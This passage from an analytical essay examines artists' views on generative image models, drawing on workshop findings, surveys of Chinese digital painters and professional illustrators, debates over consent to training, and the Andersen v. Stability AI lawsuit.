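P2, from France, worried that models imitating particular artists would lead to "dilution" of an artist's style and a "bad reputation" for the artist, since nobody can reliably trace where a generated picture came from. Labelling generated pictures would help with reputation, because viewers would no longer blame the artist for a poor imitation, but it would do little about dilution, since thousands of labelled imitations can still make a style commonplace.

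The harm from imitating a style depends on how the imitation is used. Someone who makes a few private sketches in an illustrator's style does the illustrator little damage, while a publisher who copies the style to avoid hiring the illustrator does a lot. However, dilution can build up from many uses that are each harmless, so someone who judges each use separately would miss it.

Imitation can also offend when no income is at stake. The artist Keith Haring, who died of AIDS, left his *Unfinished Painting* incomplete to show how the disease interrupts lives. In late 2023 someone posted a version completed by AI. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) recount in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* that many people found this disrespectful to Haring and to others who had died. Filling in an ordinary unfinished sketch would hardly have caused such anger, because its blank space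 would not have carried the same meaning.

Someone had fine-tuned a model on pictures of P2's fellow artist, and it generated photorealistic images of him doing things he had never done. He objected to having no control over images that were "out in the world". This partly fits the contextual view, because the images would have troubled him less on a private computer. But he had never agreed to any of them, wherever they appeared, and the people in the Grok pictures had not agreed to theirs either. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the artists' worries about such uses may conflict with their dislike of guardrails.

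### Stereotypes in a gallery and in a newspaper

The contextual view works best for stereotypes. Suppose a model always draws people from one region as poor and helpless. An artist such as P10 can exhibit the pictures to show how the media and the model's training data misrepresent that group. But if a newspaper illustrates a story with one of these pictures, readers may think it is accurate. P10 warned that AI pictures in journalism could reinforce bias.

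The difference depends on what viewers know about the picture, which an artist can only partly control. A visitor may post a photo of the exhibit without the wall text, so people who see it get the stereotype without the criticism. Viewers in the gallery may also miss the criticism. The workshops gathered artists' opinions about audiences but no reactions from audiences, so they can't show how often this kind of critical art succeeds.

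### Lost work

P6 expected film crews to lose work to image models before, during and after shooting. The group also foresaw losses in entry-level and some technical jobs. P6's own practice shows how this could happen. She felt "empowered" because she could draft concept sketches in her studio without first finding a collaborator. Drafting these sketches, which were low-stakes to her, might have been a job for the collaborator.

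The loss of beginners' jobs also weakens the case for wider access. A self-taught artist may now be able to produce good pictures but will find it harder to enter an industry that no longer hires beginners to make them.

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a change felt to people doing the work. The researchers surveyed and interviewed a group of Chinese digital painters every year from 2021, before the tools became popular, to 2025. The group started with 17 people, 11 of them professionals, and 13 took part in both of the last two years. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 10.

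| Average agreement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am positive about using generative AI in creative work" (paraphrased) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| "Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying" (paraphrased) | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

In 2022 many of the painters called AI pictures garbage. By 2024 they were using the models for backgrounds, references and rough sketches to show clients. P6 and P8 described much the same everyday uses. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same group, describes how some painters kept certain parts, such as a character's face, to paint themselves. One painter disliked AI art but felt he had to use the tools because his colleagues did.

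In a 2022 interview, one professional artist said that an AI that borrowed from her drawings without asking would be stealing her future opportunities. In 2024 she found AI extremely convenient for backgrounds. She had once made one game concept drawing a week, but by 2025 she was making three a day, or 15 in a five-day week, and her salary had barely changed.

Five painters reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment in 2025. Yet in a comparison of eight painters that year, professionals rated their worry about reduced demand and career damage at about 2.5 out of 10 on average, and hobbyists at nearly 4. A few people may have been badly hit even though the averages were low. Some painters may also have had plenty of demand for their pictures, but at lower prices.

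The largest of these studies found much more hostility. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They asked those they recruited online for evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI (92% strongly), and 88% never used it to make images. Most (80%) thought they were competing with it, and 61% reported disruption to their employment or business. More than half (54%) said AI had reduced their income, and 43% gave a neutral answer.

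Shelby and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues recruited participants in almost opposite ways. Shelby and colleagues admitted only artists who had already used image models to their workshops, and found them through a Google partner. Jiang and colleagues distributed their survey through flyers at an artists' convention, personal contacts and social media. The survey's first author, who led the recruitment, is a professional illustrator. The invitation described the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, and respondents were unpaid, so people with a grievance had more reason to take part, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Neither the enthusiasm in the workshops nor the 99% in the survey shows what artists in general think.

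The three years between the workshops and the survey don't explain the contrast well, because the Chinese painters' views moved in the opposite direction. They were most hostile in 2022, when the workshop artists were excited about the models, and mostly positive in 2025, when almost everyone in the survey disliked generative AI. Meng and colleagues recruited the painters before they could have formed a view of today's tools, so the group is less likely to lean either way. But it is small, comes from one country, and includes only people willing to talk about AI for five years.

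The survey's figures on work are probably too high for artists as a whole, for the same reason as its figures on attitudes. Even so, 54% of 378 is about 200 people if nearly everyone answered, so lost income is no longer just something artists expect. The percentage doesn't show how much they lost or whether AI was the cause. An illustrator who loses commissions may blame AI when clients have cut their budgets for other reasons. Payment records from before and after the tools arrived, compared with those of similar workers less exposed to AI, would be better evidence than opinions.

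The survey supports P5's view that harm differs between industries. About a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI use, a third said they discouraged it, and a third reported neither. Encouragement was more common in formal employment, while many of those discouraged from using AI were freelancers or dealt directly with clients. One illustrator's publishing clients enforced a ban on AI, but the illustrator's advertising clients were less strict. Another artist said the flood of AI pictures had brought in more customers because people wanted handmade things.

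### Between two public arguments

In public debate, some people argue that AI democratises creativity by letting anyone make pictures. Others argue that it commodifies creativity by turning pictures into cheap goods and exploiting the people who used to make them. Shelby and colleagues found that the workshop artists accepted parts of both arguments. The two can be compatible, since the first is mainly about people who couldn't make pictures before and the second is about people who sell their skill at making them.

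Shelby and colleagues describe these mixed views using the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that every medium has four effects on society.

| Effect of a medium | Examples from the artists' theories |
|---|---|
| It enhances some human activity | Faster creative work, easier communication of abstract ideas, wider access, more job displacement, more influence for AI companies |
| It makes something older obsolete | Some artistic labour and entry-level jobs |
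| It retrieves an earlier practice in a new form | Direct representation, along with old stereotypes and power relations |
| Pushed far enough, it reverses into something else | Loss of creative identity and of artists' control over their work, stronger existing power structures |

The scheme covers both benefits and harms without requiring an overall judgment of the technology, but it gives no way to weigh them, and its categories overlap. Lost jobs appear both as something the models increase and as something they make obsolete. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the view that harm depends on context, because McLuhan's effects come with the medium, however any one person uses it. For example, an illustrator can't prevent the loss of entry-level jobs by using the models thoughtfully.

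### Consent to training

All the workshop artists wanted developers to get meaningful consent before training a model on artists' pictures, whatever the model would later produce. This seems at first to conflict with their view of harm. If harm depends entirely on how people use a model, training on a picture should be harmless until someone makes a damaging image.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different stages. The contextual theory is about harm "from use", and training comes before use. An artist can think that developers should ask permission before training on people's pictures, and also that a finished picture is harmful only in some settings. But then the contextual theory covers only part of what the artists object to, because taking pictures without asking is wrong regardless of how the generated images are later used.

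Artists may also want to be asked for consent before their work goes into a model, because they can't foresee the contexts in which the model will be used. The same uncertainty makes consent harder to give, since a developer who trains a general-purpose model can't tell an artist what all its users will do. Permission for training alone wouldn't address much of the worry about later uses.

Artists who refuse generative AI make similar distinctions. Taylor and colleagues, most of whom had also run the workshops with DALL-E 3 and GPT-4, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States about AI in the spring of 2024. Only one made a living mainly from art. Most never or rarely used generative AI, and several objected strongly to training models on artists' work without permission. One fan artist compared it to tracing another artist's drawing, which fan artists condemn, and contrasted it with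 using a template that its maker had shared for others to use. Another artist thought consent would make the models "a lot more ethical" but still feared that people would use them to make derogatory pictures.

Some of these artists also judged AI by its context. One was more comfortable with personal use than with uses that made a profit or took people's jobs. So the workshop enthusiasts aren't the only artists who firmly demand consent but are flexible about use. When developers hadn't asked for consent, the workshop artists kept using the models, while several of the refusers avoided them, and one stopped putting art online because they didn't trust companies to respect an opt-out.

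Training only with consent would also have a drawback for critical art such as P10's. Developers might then use fewer biased media pictures, which would make the model fairer but less representative of the media he was criticising.

### The artists' lawsuit

American courts have yet to decide whether developers of image models needed artists' permission to train on their work. The main case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, began in a federal court in California in January 2023. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, three artists alleged that companies had trained models on billions of pictures taken from the internet without permission, and that the models produced works "in the style" of the artists. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

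Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original claims in October 2023 but allowed the artists to revise them. In August 2024 he let their direct copyright infringement claims proceed. According to JIPEL, New York University's journal of intellectual property and entertainment law, he found two theories plausible. One is that a model is itself an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form. The other is that distributing the model amounts to distributing those works. Both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form. Orrick said he would consider that question again at summary judgment, when a judge can decide claims without a trial.

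These theories are closer to the demand for consent than to the contextual view, because they depend on whether copying occurred, not on whether a particular picture did damage. They address P2's fear of dilution less well, since US copyright protects particular works rather than a general style. BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI* notes that the artists also brought claims of false endorsement (wrongly suggesting that someone approves of a product) and trade dress (a distinctive look by which buyers recognize who made something). These claims fall under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, and continue only against Midjourney.

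On 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing he will consider summary judgment and whether the plaintiffs may also sue on behalf of other artists. He has not set a trial date.
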